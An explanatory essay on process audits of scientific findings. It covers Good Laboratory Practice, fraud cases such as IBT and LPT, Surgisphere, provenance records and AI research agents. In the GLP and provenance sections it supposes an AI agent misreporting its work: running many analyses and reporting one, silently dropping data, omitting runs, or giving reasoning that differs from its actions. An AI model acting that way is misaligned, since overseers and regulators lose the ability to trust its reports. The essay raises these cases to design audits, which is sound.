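# Auditing the process behind an AI finding instead of the finding itself

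## What a signatory vouches for when the result cannot be checked

In a process audit, an auditor examines how someone produced a finding, using the plan for the work, the data records and the logs to check whether they followed the rules. In a product check, someone tests the finding itself, for example by independently replicating an experiment or reading a proof line by line. Drug regulators have relied on process audits for decades because they cannot repeat every study that companies send them. Many more people are now in the regulators' position because of AI research systems, in which AI agents form hypotheses, run experiments or analyses, and write up the results. These people have to act on findings they cannot test, and often one of them has to sign.

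Suppose an official at a chemicals agency receives a report written by an AI agent. It concludes that Cashmeran, a synthetic fragrance ingredient, is unlikely to interfere with human hormones. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) describes such an agent, which staff at the firm Human Chemical Co. built and used on Cashmeran. Given the chemical's registry number, the agent ran a series of toxicity predictions on proprietary models, got two predicted breakdown products from an open-source tool, and combined the chemical's known properties, from the scientific literature and regulators' statements, into a report. The firm kept human experts involved, but the official has no such experts. Nobody at the agency can run the proprietary models or work out by hand why they scored the molecule as they did, and the official still has to accept or reject the conclusion.

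Officials will probably see more submissions of this sort. On September 21, 2026, the FDA, the US drug regulator, issued a rule clarifying that drug developers can use non-animal methods, including computer models, to test a product's safety before human trials. The rule did not change the standard of evidence. According to *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, regulators accept computer toxicity tools mainly for screening and setting priorities, not as the only support for a safety decision. So a real official would usually have other evidence to consider.

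A check of the finding itself, such as an animal study, may be less accurate than the AI model that produced the finding. *From Animal to Algorithm*, a set of slides by the FDA scientist Tong, gives an example involving liver injury. The AI model DeepDILI sorts drugs into those that injure the liver and those that do not. Its developers trained it on 753 drugs that the FDA approved before 1997 and tested it on 249 approved later, and it was right about 70% of the time. Tong puts the accuracy of rat studies on the same question below 50%. The two figures come from different sets of drugs, so the gap between them is only a rough estimate, but Tong also reports that the model outperformed animal studies on three sets of compounds that its developers had not used. If the model is more accurate, a rat study that contradicts it does not show which of the two is wrong.

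Better checks on the finding itself may be available. When DeepDILI agreed with tests on small laboratory-grown clusters of cells, accuracy approached 90%, though the lists contained only 32 to 37 drugs. An official who can get a check like that should get it. If nobody can, or if the only available check is weak, the official can still examine the process.

### Three links between an audit and a conclusion

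A process audit supports a conclusion only if three things hold:

1. The record matches what happened.
2. What happened followed the protocol, which is the plan, fixed before the study starts, for what the researchers will do and how they will analyse the results.
3. The protocol tends to yield true answers.

If any of these fails, the audit no longer supports the conclusion, although the conclusion may still be true by luck. Medicine has a fairly pure example of each failure.

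In 2018 the medical journal *JAMA* published a randomised trial of a programme to help hospital patients manage chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. The programme appeared to reduce hospital admissions and emergency visits, but the researchers later found that they had swapped the two groups. *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019) explains that the original file labelled the groups 1 and 2, and that someone recoded them as 0 and 1 the wrong way round. Correcting the labels reversed the result. NEJM Journal Watch reported that patients in the programme had 1.4 admissions and emergency visits over six months, compared with 0.7 for patients with usual care.

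The error was in a file that prepared the data for analysis. It corrupted the record of which patient belonged to which group, though it could also be called a departure from the analysis plan. It did not affect how the trial allocated or treated anyone, and a randomised comparison is a sound way to answer the question. The data analyst had run test analyses, but nothing looked wrong because the output showed a variable named "arm" with no indication of which arm was which. An auditor who compared the analysis file with the original allocation list would have caught the error, which a referee could not have found from the paper alone.

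A trial with a good plan and an honest record can still go wrong if people do not follow the plan. *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* (Yelland, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of antibiotics in ambulances that used sealed envelopes to allocate treatment. Half of the envelopes called for antibiotics, but some ambulance staff kept opening envelopes until they found one that did, and 57% of patients ended up in the antibiotic group. The protocol was sound, and the trial's own figures revealed the imbalance. But if staff did this more often for patients who looked sicker, for example, the two groups were no longer comparable.

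This can happen without anyone bending the rules. In PREDIMED, a trial of the Mediterranean diet, 11 recruitment sites worked by hand from a paper allocation list. One site skipped the first page. Staff at some others assumed that each row could serve only one participant, so they passed over allocations they should have used. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper. In another trial, which Yelland and colleagues describe without naming, a staff member used some allocations for several participants, and the coordinator then gave the affected people new identity numbers without recording which old numbers these replaced. Afterwards no one could establish whether those participants had received their assigned treatment. An auditor has only the record to test whether people followed the protocol, so a gap in the record leaves both questions open.

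TGN1412 is the hardest case for anyone who relies on process audits, because its safety studies passed their audit. It was an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. In March 2006, six volunteers at Northwick Park Hospital in London received it in its first human trial. Within 12 hours, all six were in intensive care with a violent immune reaction called a cytokine storm. All survived, but one lost fingers and toes, according to *TGN1412 10 years on* by Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC). NIBSC tested the leftover drug and found it identical to the material used in the earlier safety tests.

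BioWorld reported that the UK medicines regulator found no irregularities in the company's preclinical work and concluded that the toxicology studies on monkeys had complied with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), the legal rules for how laboratories plan, perform, record, archive and report non-clinical safety studies. Inspectors found lapses at the clinic that ran the human trial, including an incomplete medical record and an inadequately trained doctor, but judged that these were unlikely to have contributed to the trial's outcome. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (2007) reports that an official expert group concluded that the preclinical studies "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans" even though they had met the regulatory requirements.

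That clean result calls for some caution, because the regulator had itself authorised the trial and a lawyer for two of the injured men called its report "totally inadequate". But later laboratory work explains the disaster without any misconduct. NIBSC scientists added the drug to human blood cells and saw no reaction. When they instead dried it onto the plastic wells that held the cells, human cells reacted violently and monkey cells did not. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* gives a likely reason. The drug acts on CD28, a protein on the surface of immune cells, and the type of cell that mainly drives the reaction loses CD28 as it matures in macaques but not in humans. More careful work on the same monkeys would therefore not have exposed the danger.

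These cases differ in where an auditor could have found the problem. A study's own files can show whether the record is accurate and whether people followed the protocol, but not whether the protocol leads to the truth. The files of the monkey studies were in order. Evidence that a protocol works has to come from outside the study, usually from how the method performed on cases where the answer is already known. DeepDILI's result on 249 later drugs is evidence of this kind, and it means that even a perfectly recorded and executed run of the model would misclassify roughly three drugs in ten. The question a model answers also matters, as well as its accuracy. *AI snake oil?* (Hartung, Rao and colleagues, 2026) points out that current models often label a compound as harmful or harmless to the liver without taking account of dose. An official who needs to know a safe dose cannot get one from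 such a model, even if its records are in order.

### Why following the rules does not guarantee the answer

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) sorted procedures by whether there is a standard for the right outcome that does not depend on the procedure and, if so, whether there is a procedure that is sure to meet it.

Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure that is sure to reach it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake, where the fair outcome is equal shares. If the person who cuts the cake must take the last piece, that person will cut equally to get the largest piece possible. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no sure way to reach it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but no set of legal rules always achieves this,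 so a court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. When people make a series of fair bets, willingly and without cheating, the resulting distribution of money is fair because fair bets produced it.

Rawls was writing about how a society should distribute goods, but empirical research closely fits his description of the criminal trial. Whether Cashmeran interferes with human hormones does not depend on how researchers run the study, and no known procedure is sure to find the answer. Researchers study samples, animals, cell cultures and computer models in place of the people they want to learn about, and any of these can mislead, as the macaques did. Chance can mislead too. If researchers apply the usual 5% significance threshold to treatments that do nothing, about one trial in twenty will show a "significant"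 effect even if they follow every rule.

Rawls calls it a miscarriage of justice when a properly conducted criminal trial reaches the wrong verdict through an unlucky combination of circumstances and no human fault. TGN1412 looks like the scientific counterpart. It is a mistake to treat research like a series of fair bets, where the outcome stands if everyone kept to the rules, because keeping to the rules doesn't guarantee that a conclusion about toxicity is correct.

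Some steps within a study do resemble fair bets, though, and random allocation is the clearest example. No independent standard determines which patient belongs in which group, so the allocation is right because a random draw produced it. Rawls insists that someone must actually carry out such a procedure, and that an outcome is not fair merely because a fair procedure could have led to it. In the ambulance trial, the staff who reopened envelopes would have spoiled the allocation even if they had happened to produce an even split. Inspecting the finished groups could not have shown that the allocation was random, so an audit of the process is the only real check on a step like this.

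Mathematical results can be checked more directly. A proof-checking program can settle whether a formal statement follows from its axioms. But *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) warns that a passing check covers only the formal text the program was given. The paper stresses the fidelity gap, the possible difference between an author's claim and the formal statement or code that was checked.

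### Why the question has become pressing

Scientists have always accepted some findings they could not check themselves, but one difference now is the volume. Eigner and colleagues cite OpenAI's October 2026 release of 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, more than human referees can read in any reasonable time.

The other change is that an AI agent did the work. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that people trust research they have not verified partly because they can question its authors, and because authors who mislead others can lose their reputations and careers. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its explanation of its reasoning may not match what it did. Mo proposes that research tools automatically record the work as it proceeds, so that trust can rest on observation instead of social pressure.

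Automatic recording helps keep the record accurate and show whether an agent followed the protocol, but it does much less to show that the protocol was any good. Mo in effect grants this by separating "can we see what happened?" from "can we verify the results?" An agent can also run for days or weeks and leave behind more than a scientist has time to read. Someone must therefore still answer for the result, and Mo wants a human to remain accountable for each contribution an AI makes.

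### Basic terms

A signatory is the person or body that signs a statement about a finding or the process behind it, and the wording determines what they vouch for. Someone who signs "this study followed its protocol" vouches for what happened and needs an accurate record of it. Signing "Cashmeran does not interfere with hormones" also means vouching for the method, which requires evidence from outside the study. A compliance statement is of the first, narrower kind. In it, the signatory declares that a laboratory or research team did a study under a named set of rules, and lists any exceptions.

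A clean audit is a process audit that found no serious departure from the rules. Auditors of AI work rely mainly on two kinds of record. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who or what changed it, and when. An execution log records what an AI research system did, including its commands, code, tool outputs and written reasoning. For the Cashmeran report, an auditor could use provenance to trace a toxicity figure back to its source, and the execution log to check which predictions the agent ran and whether it left any of them out. The context of use is the specific question and role for which someone means to rely on an AI model's output. Sorting chemicals for further testing and clearing a chemical for sale are different contexts of use.

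## How Good Laboratory Practice certifies a study

Good Laboratory Practice grew out of a fraud that regulators could not have seen in the reports they received. In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Northbrook, Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all tests done by the country's private laboratories. Companies used the results to persuade the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticides for sale, that their products were safe. In 1976 the FDA noticed inconsistent data in one IBT study and began to examine the others more closely.

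Some of the data was fabricated. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, later testified that staff had not weighed the rats at some of the required times, and that his superior, Paul Wright, filled the gaps with made-up numbers. Caretakers described colleagues replacing dead animals with live ones without recording it. In 1981 a federal grand jury charged Wright and three others over a study of trichlorocarbanilide, an antibacterial agent in soap. According to the indictment, their report gave the study's length as 24 months, although many rats had been in it for much less time, and understated how many had died. A court convicted three of the four in 1983.

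Regulators were left with thousands of studies that they could neither trust nor quickly repeat. The Amicus Journal (1983) reported that pathologists at the FDA and the EPA and in Canada and Sweden began auditing them in late 1979. EPA reviewers first checked whether the raw data supported a study's final report. If the study passed, they checked whether it met the agency's guidelines. They also looked for the gaps that invalid studies had left in each chemical's file, but this took so long that the agency stopped doing it in April 1982. It then told companies it would assume they had to replace an invalid study unless they could convince it otherwise. It assumed the same about studies that a company had chosen not to audit.

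EPA (1983) noted that many products had needed lengthy retesting. In April 1982 the union federation AFL-CIO and the environmental group NRDC counted about 200 pesticides still in use that were supported by IBT studies. In a letter, ENSSER, a European network of scientists, put the share of US pesticides in doubt at 15%.

A wider FDA survey found problems similar to IBT's at other laboratories, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a short history by RQA, a professional association for quality auditors. The FDA published its GLP regulations, 21 CFR Part 58, in December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979. The EPA issued its own in November 1983. Foreign companies that wanted to sell in the United States now had to show that their safety tests met American rules, and this requirement threatened to become a trade barrier. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that now has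 38 member countries, adopted common Principles of GLP in 1981 and revised them in 1997.

### One study from plan to archive

Suppose the maker of Cashmeran, the fragrance ingredient from the earlier example, pays a contract laboratory to give it to rats daily for 90 days. Under the OECD Principles, the laboratory's management appoints a study director, one named person who controls the whole study and is responsible for it. Before work starts, the director signs and dates the study plan, which is GLP's term for the protocol. Written standard operating procedures cover routine tasks such as weighing a rat or calibrating a balance, so the plan only needs to describe what is specific to this study.

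Technicians then mix the Cashmeran into corn oil. OECD's FAQ on GLP classes failure to determine the mixture's concentration, evenness and stability as a deviation from GLP. The study director must report the deviation in the compliance statement and assess its effect on the study's validity. A study can therefore go ahead with a known defect, as long as readers can see it.

Raw data are the original records of what people observed and instruments measured, or verified copies of those records. Whoever makes an entry must make it promptly, date it, and sign or initial it. A correction must leave the old entry readable and give a reason. Under these rules, Wright would have had to leave gaps in the weight table or forge dated entries in other people's names.

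GLP distinguishes deliberate changes to a study's plan, called amendments, from accidental departures, called deviations. If the director decides in week four to add a thyroid hormone test, the director signs an amendment. If a technician forgets to weigh the rats in week six, the director records the deviation and judges whether it matters. When a laboratory stops a study early, OECD requires an amendment that explains why and an updated entry in the master schedule, the laboratory's list of all its studies. A sponsor that dislikes the early results therefore cannot properly end a GLP study without leaving a record.

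Most data now pass through software. In August 2026, the OECD added an answer about databases, saying that a laboratory should be able to trace processed data back to the raw data and reconstruct every processing step.

Meanwhile, a quality assurance unit inspects the work. Its staff are employees or contractors of the same laboratory, but they report to management and take no part in the studies they inspect. They check that the study plan is complete, watch critical phases such as dosing, and compare the final report with the raw data. Once the director has signed that report, OECD requires any change to be made through a signed amendment that gives the reason and shows both the original and the new text. The director adds a statement on compliance for the changes, and quality assurance inspects the amendment and signs again.

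The plan, report, raw data and specimens then go to an archive under a designated archivist. Electronic records need a lock that prevents anyone from altering or deleting them undetected.

Government inspectors come last, and they usually inspect the laboratory as a whole instead of this study. They look over the premises and audit a few studies, comparing raw data with reports and checking whether staff followed the plans. They may read the quality assurance unit's internal reports to judge whether the unit is doing its job, but OECD forbids using those reports as an easy way to find a laboratory's faults. Presumably internal auditors would write less frankly if inspectors used their reports that way.

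Inspection frequency varies a lot. German laboratories need an inspection every three years to keep their status. In the United States, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the EPA inspected 51 to 80 of an estimated 1,400 pesticide-testing laboratories a year in fiscal years 2009 to 2013. At that rate, an average laboratory would wait roughly 18 to 27 years between inspections.

### What each signature covers

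The finished Cashmeran report contains two signed statements. In Germany, the laboratory also holds a certificate from the government.

| Who signs | What they vouch for |
|---|---|
| Study director | Accepts responsibility for the validity of the data, and declares how far the study complied with GLP |
| Quality assurance unit | Lists its inspections, with their dates and the phases it inspected, and when it reported the results to management and the study director; confirms that the final report reflects the raw data |
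| German monitoring authority | Confirms that the laboratory is able to conduct certain types of study in compliance with GLP |

Neither the director nor the quality assurance unit certifies that Cashmeran is safe, or that a 90-day rat study can show it. The director comes closer, because US rules make the director responsible for interpreting the results as well as running the study, and therefore for what the report concludes about the rats.

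The quality assurance statement is narrower. In it, the quality assurance unit confirms that the report matches the raw data. The unit has direct knowledge of whether those data match what happened to the rats only for the phases its staff watched. The study director, not the unit, is responsible for declaring the whole study compliant.

Under EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989), the applicant, the sponsor and the study director sign one of three declarations about a pesticide study. They can declare that it complied, or describe in detail how it did not. The third option is for a person who neither sponsored nor conducted the study and does not know whether it complied, so it carries almost no information about compliance. An official therefore has to read a signed GLP statement to know which declaration it contains.

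The German certificate concerns what a laboratory "is able to conduct", not how it conducted any particular study. Its wording comes from the *Chemikaliengesetz*, Germany's chemicals act. Fraunhofer ITEM's *GLP Bescheinigung 2024* (2024), for example, certifies the research institute for five categories of test, from physical-chemical testing to safety pharmacology of the lung.

### Why other countries accept the study

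Suppose the laboratory is in Germany and the official deciding about Cashmeran works in Japan. Under Mutual Acceptance of Data, which the OECD's governing council adopted in 1981, the Japanese agency must accept the German data for its assessment if the laboratory followed both the OECD Principles of GLP and the OECD Test Guideline for that kind of study. Two later council decisions required countries to inspect their laboratories and opened the system to countries outside the OECD. OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice* collects the Principles and all three decisions.

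GLP covers the record and whether the laboratory kept to its plan, while the Test Guideline is meant to supply a sound method. When a study meets both conditions, the official has to accept its data but can still disagree with the laboratory about what they mean.

Mutual acceptance means companies don't have to repeat the same study on more animals in every market. But the official in Japan then depends on German inspectors, and any problem they miss goes unnoticed in every country that accepts the study.

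Many laboratories also hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. OECD describes the differences between this accreditation and GLP as generally philosophical. Accreditation assessors judge whether a laboratory can perform particular tests competently by looking at how it validated its methods, how uncertain its measurements are, and how its results compare when several laboratories measure the same sample. GLP is about whether an outsider could reconstruct a particular study afterwards. A laboratory need not validate its methods under GLP, but OECD expects full validation before anyone treats the results as valid.

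Comparisons on shared samples give a signatory who cannot check a finding something that GLP lacks, because they test the laboratory's answers and not just its paperwork, though they cover only measurements. An accredited laboratory may be very good at measuring Cashmeran in blood, but its accreditation does not require one person to be in charge of a 90-day study or an independent auditor to watch the dosing. OECD permits a laboratory to work under both standards as long as each GLP study follows the Principles in full.

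### LPT Hamburg

GLP did not stop accusations of fraud. In 1991 the EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories, in Texas, for allegedly falsifying pesticide data. Craven became the first US chemical testing laboratory to face charges after the GLP rules took effect. A later German case is more useful here, because inspectors had audited the laboratory just before the accusations became public.

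The Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology (LPT) was a contract laboratory in Hamburg, with further sites at Mienenbüttel and Löhndorf. In September 2019 inspectors audited six of its studies, including one that the European Food Safety Authority had selected, and found no relevant deviations. The government of Lower Saxony reported this in its answer to a parliamentary question, *Welche Studien zu Pestiziden wurden vom Tierversuchslabor LPT in Mienenbüttel durchgeführt?* (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2020).

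In October 2019 the German television programme FAKT broadcast undercover footage of animals at Mienenbüttel, and on November 5 it broadcast former employees' claims that LPT had falsified studies. *Extensive chemical safety fraud uncovered at German testing laboratory*, by the campaign site GMWatch, translates some of their accounts. One described receiving new values to enter on a blank form, which then got the old date and the employee's signature. Another said that staff replaced an animal that had died in the high-dose group, and later put the dead animal's tattoo number with the replacement's organs to hide the death. *Dangerous Confidence in “Good Laboratory Practice”* (2020), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites reports that the manipulation went back to 2005.

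The authorities' findings mostly concerned the treatment of animals. In January 2020 the district of Harburg revoked LPT's permit to keep animals at Mienenbüttel after finding the company unreliable, a finding the state government shared. LPT challenged the decision but withdrew its case, which the court closed in November 2020, according to Niedersächsischer Landtag. Hamburg withdrew its own permit in February 2020. The petition update *Second LPT Laboratory is forced to shut down!* (Carolin I, 2020) quoted a press release in which the city cited violations of documentation duties as well as of animal welfare law. A court ruling later let the Hamburg site resume work, according to Cruelty Free International's *LPT laboratory allowed to reopen*.

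The claim that studies were falsified remained an allegation. Prosecutors in Stade opened a fraud case but passed it to Hamburg without investigating it themselves, as the justice ministry explained in Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Was wurde aus den Ermittlungen zu den Missständen im Tierversuchslabor Mienenbüttel?* (2021). In March 2020 the GLP inspectors had not reached a final verdict. They had formed their provisional view before they knew of the accusations, so they had asked LPT for more evidence and were auditing further studies.

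The September audit cannot settle whether the former employees were telling the truth. Inspectors would find raw data that agreed with the reports if the employees were lying, and probably also if they were telling the truth, because the staff would then have rewritten the raw data to fit. To detect the rewriting, an inspector needs a record that the forger did not control, such as a supplier's delivery notes for the animals or the time stamps from an electronic balance.

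Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) conceded in *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020) that GLP cannot rule out falsification, but maintained that falsification takes "high effort and criminal energy". The employees' accounts suggest that it might take less effort, since filling in a new form and backdating it is not hard when the people who would notice work for the same company.

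The institute argued more convincingly that the consequences were limited. LPT had produced 24 of the studies in Europe's assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate, but reviewers had considered them alongside more than 900 other studies and publications. Most of the 24 dealt with short-term effects and with skin and eye irritation, and none tested long-term toxicity, which is the essential basis for judging whether glyphosate causes cancer. The institute therefore saw no reason to question the overall assessment. European assessors took a similar position in Ctgb's *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020), saying they would reject LPT's studies if someone proved fraud or raised serious doubts about the laboratory's procedures. Evidence from other laboratories supported the conclusion about glyphosate, but a decision that rested on one LPT study would have had no such support.

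### A GLP study run by AI agents

GLP applies to experiments that examine a substance, in a laboratory or in the environment, to produce safety data for a regulator. The agent that wrote the Cashmeran report only gathered predictions and published information, so GLP would probably not cover its work. GLP would cover an AI research system that planned a cell test of Cashmeran, sent instructions to laboratory robots and analysed the results.

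OECD's list of answers has none on AI, and its newest entries date from August 10, 2026. OECD's position paper on IT security (2024) does not mention AI either, though another OECD document may cover it. Quality auditors have started to discuss AI, and the *GLP* page of DARQA, a Dutch association in the field, lists a spring 2026 event on AI in practice. For now, a laboratory can start from the general rules on roles, records and software.

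The study director would have to be a person. The Principles define the study director as an individual, and US rules call for a scientist or other professional with suitable education, training and experience. German law also makes a false compliance statement a crime, and no court can punish an AI agent. An agent could still draft the plan, schedule the work and propose amendments. Deviations would be harder to handle because the director must judge whether each one affected the result, and agents working around the clock may produce more of them than one person can review. OECD already tells laboratories to consider a person's workload before giving them several GLP roles. The same caution should apply to a director who signs for dozens of automated studies at once.

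Standard operating procedures would need to cover the agent's standing instructions, the tools it may use and the exact version of the model. If the vendor updated the model during the study without warning, the laboratory would have to record the change as a deviation.

Raw data would include instrument readings, images and tool outputs as the agent first received them, but not the agent's summary of them. The laboratory should also keep the original output of any outside model it relied on, since the output couldn't be reproduced if the vendor withdrew the model.

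The agents' written reasoning is harder to classify, but there is a precedent in pathology. When a second pathologist reviews the first one's reading of tissue slides, the OECD expects the laboratory to keep their correspondence about any difference in interpretation that may affect the study's conclusions. By the same logic, if two agents disagree about whether the cells reacted to Cashmeran and one changes its answer, the laboratory should keep their exchange in the study file.

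Good Laboratory Practice is weak at exposing repeated analyses of the same data. The master schedule would show that a laboratory had abandoned a study, but it does not list the analyses within each study. An agent could analyse the same cell data fifty ways and report one without adding a line to the schedule. The study plan would have to state which analysis counts, and the laboratory would have to keep the other forty-nine.

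A second AI agent could help with quality assurance by comparing every number in the report with the raw data. It would technically satisfy the independence rule if it took no part in the study. But if it ran on the same model as the first agent, it might misread the same table in the same way, so a human auditor would still need to check some of the work before signing. The OECD also wants different people to administer a database and the application that writes to it, so that nobody can bypass the application and change results unnoticed. An agent with both sets of permissions would defeat that safeguard.

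An inspector visiting this laboratory could examine the study plan, the agents' instructions, the laboratory's tests of the software, the execution logs and the archive, but might not be able to examine the vendor's model. The OECD lets laboratories use IT suppliers that no GLP inspector monitors, as long as management, with input from quality assurance, verifies that the supplier has a suitable quality system. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the inspector might see little more than the laboratory's acceptance tests and whatever the vendor chose to disclose.

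The difficulty from LPT would also recur in a new form. If one agent writes both the raw record and the report, a match between them shows only that the agent was consistent. The inspector would learn more from instruments that time-stamp their own readings and store them where the agent cannot change them.

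## Tracing the data and fixing the protocol in advance

An auditor traces a reported number back through every file and script to the original measurement. This is easier when everyone records the steps in the same way. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for recording these steps. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its core.

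PROV describes a history using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as one version of a data file. An activity, such as running a script, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Named relations connect them. *Used* links an activity to a file it read, *wasGeneratedBy* links a file to the activity that produced it, and *actedOnBehalfOf* links an agent to the agent it was working for.

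### From a raw file to a reported number

Suppose an AI research system tests Cashmeran on human cells and reports that it lowered the activity of a hormone receptor by 4%. A plate reader took eight measurements, four from untreated wells and four from wells with Cashmeran. The provenance record might look like this:

| Activity | What it used | What it generated | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
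| Read the plate | Plate 7 | Raw file. Untreated: 98, 103, 99, 100. Treated: 97, 95, 60, 96 | Plate reader, on behalf of the laboratory |
| Clean the data | Raw file, plate layout, cleaning script | Table of seven readings, without the 60 | AI agent, on behalf of the study director |
| Compare the averages | Cleaned table, analysis script | Result: 100 untreated, 96 treated | AI agent, on behalf of the study director |
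| Write the report | Result | "Cashmeran lowered receptor activity by 4%" | AI agent, on behalf of the study director |

An auditor who works up from the bottom row can recompute the 4% and will notice that the agent dropped a well. With that well included, the treated average is 87 and the reduction is 13%. The agent may have had a good reason, such as an air bubble in the well. The record shows what the agent removed and at which step, so the auditor has enough information to ask the study director about it.

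If the chain is complete and accurate, it proves that the reported number follows from the raw file by the listed steps, and it shows who was responsible for each step. Software can detect some contradictions in a PROV record, such as a script using a file before the file existed. But a false record can still be consistent. If the agent ran a second plate and never entered it, nothing in the table above would look wrong.

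The raw file may also be wrong. A laboratory can detect later changes to a file by storing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. But if the plate reader was badly calibrated when it took the readings, the file will still match its hash even though the readings are wrong.

Good data can also mislead if they don't measure what the reader wants to know. Claude Science, a desktop app that Anthropic released in June 2026, attaches to each figure the code that made it, the software environment, a plain-language account and the full message history. *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher, describes a trial on the day of the app's release. The app compared the earliest and latest assessments of 36,492 species and other groups on the IUCN Red List, the main international inventory of extinction risk. Amphibians and mammals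 seemed to be improving. The app's report included a warning that this was almost certainly not a real recovery, because assessors also move species between categories when they learn more or change their criteria. The list's official index, which counts only genuine changes, shows deterioration in the groups that assessors have covered fully. Someone who traced the apparent improvement back to its source would have found no faulty step.

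The same researcher glanced through the code, spotted choices that a human analyst might not have made, and planned to verify everything before writing a paper. So the record was useful, but only because someone who knew the subject read it.

### Surgisphere

In May 2020 two leading medical journals published studies of Covid-19 patients that relied on a database belonging to Surgisphere, a small company in the Chicago area. Its founder, Sapan Desai, co-wrote both studies. *Cardiovascular Disease, Drug Therapy, and Mortality in Covid-19* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020) covered 8,910 patients at 169 hospitals. Three weeks later *The Lancet* published *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, which covered 96,032 patients at 671 hospitals. It reported that 18% of patients who received hydroxychloroquine alone died in hospital, compared with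 9.3% of patients who received none of the drugs under study. Within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its own international trial.

Outside researchers soon noticed that the *Lancet* paper counted more Covid-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than Australia had officially recorded by that date. Surgisphere replied that it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong category. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking for details of the data, and several Australian hospitals told *The Guardian* that they were not involved in the database.

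Desai's co-authors on the *Lancet* paper then commissioned an independent audit. Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, its contracts with hospitals or the full report of an earlier audit, saying this would breach client agreements and confidentiality. The auditors withdrew, and on June 4 both journals published retractions. In *The Lancet*, the three co-authors wrote that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".

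In PROV terms, the chain had no beginning. Readers could follow the analysis from Surgisphere's table to the published death rates, but they had only the company's word for everything before that table. The retractions did not establish whether the patient records existed, because nobody outside the company had managed to check. Confidentiality is a real constraint on medical data, but it did not justify withholding everything the auditors wanted, since a hospital can confirm that it supplied records without revealing anything about a patient.

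An auditor should not treat missing provenance as proof that a conclusion is false. RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, later found that 27% of patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who received usual care, a difference small enough to be chance. A doctor who had stopped prescribing the drug because of the *Lancet* paper would have made a reasonable decision on worthless evidence. But the trial did not support the paper's suggestion that the drug made patients much more likely to die.

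### The enzyme system that 950 agents found

Surgisphere's auditors wanted to know where patient data came from. A similar dispute began in September 2026 over the origin of an idea. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The company said its AI model Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

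The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and a run of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, and the company claimed only the pattern around it as new, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

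*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the search ran. Anthropic's team gave the agents one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, without human input, they recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. They found ART on a side path, when an agent reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that repeats were visible "by eye". Before filing its report, that agent counted the repeats, checked whether they matched any known system and looked for earlier publications.

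Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished work with Claude. The argument that followed mixed up three separate questions: whether the finding is correct, whether the agents reached it independently, and who found it first.

Nobody in the dispute has denied that the repeats exist. Mestre's complaint supports the finding, since a second team says it saw the same thing. Anyone with the phage sequences can look for the repeats, so this is a rare case where checking the finding is easier than auditing the process behind it. The system's function is still unclear. Anthropic's scientists found in laboratory tests that the repeats give rise to distinct short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active. The biologist Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared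 post that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out its function. That requires experiments, and a record of who noticed the cluster can't help with it.

**Human direction.** Anthropic's statements vary on how much people directed the work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), an unsigned blog post, compares them. According to the announcement, the scientists' involvement was limited to "the initial prompt and the lab work". Anthropic's technical report describes a second phase, after the search, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". These statements can all be true if "found" refers only to the first phase. Hunt (2026), in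 *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

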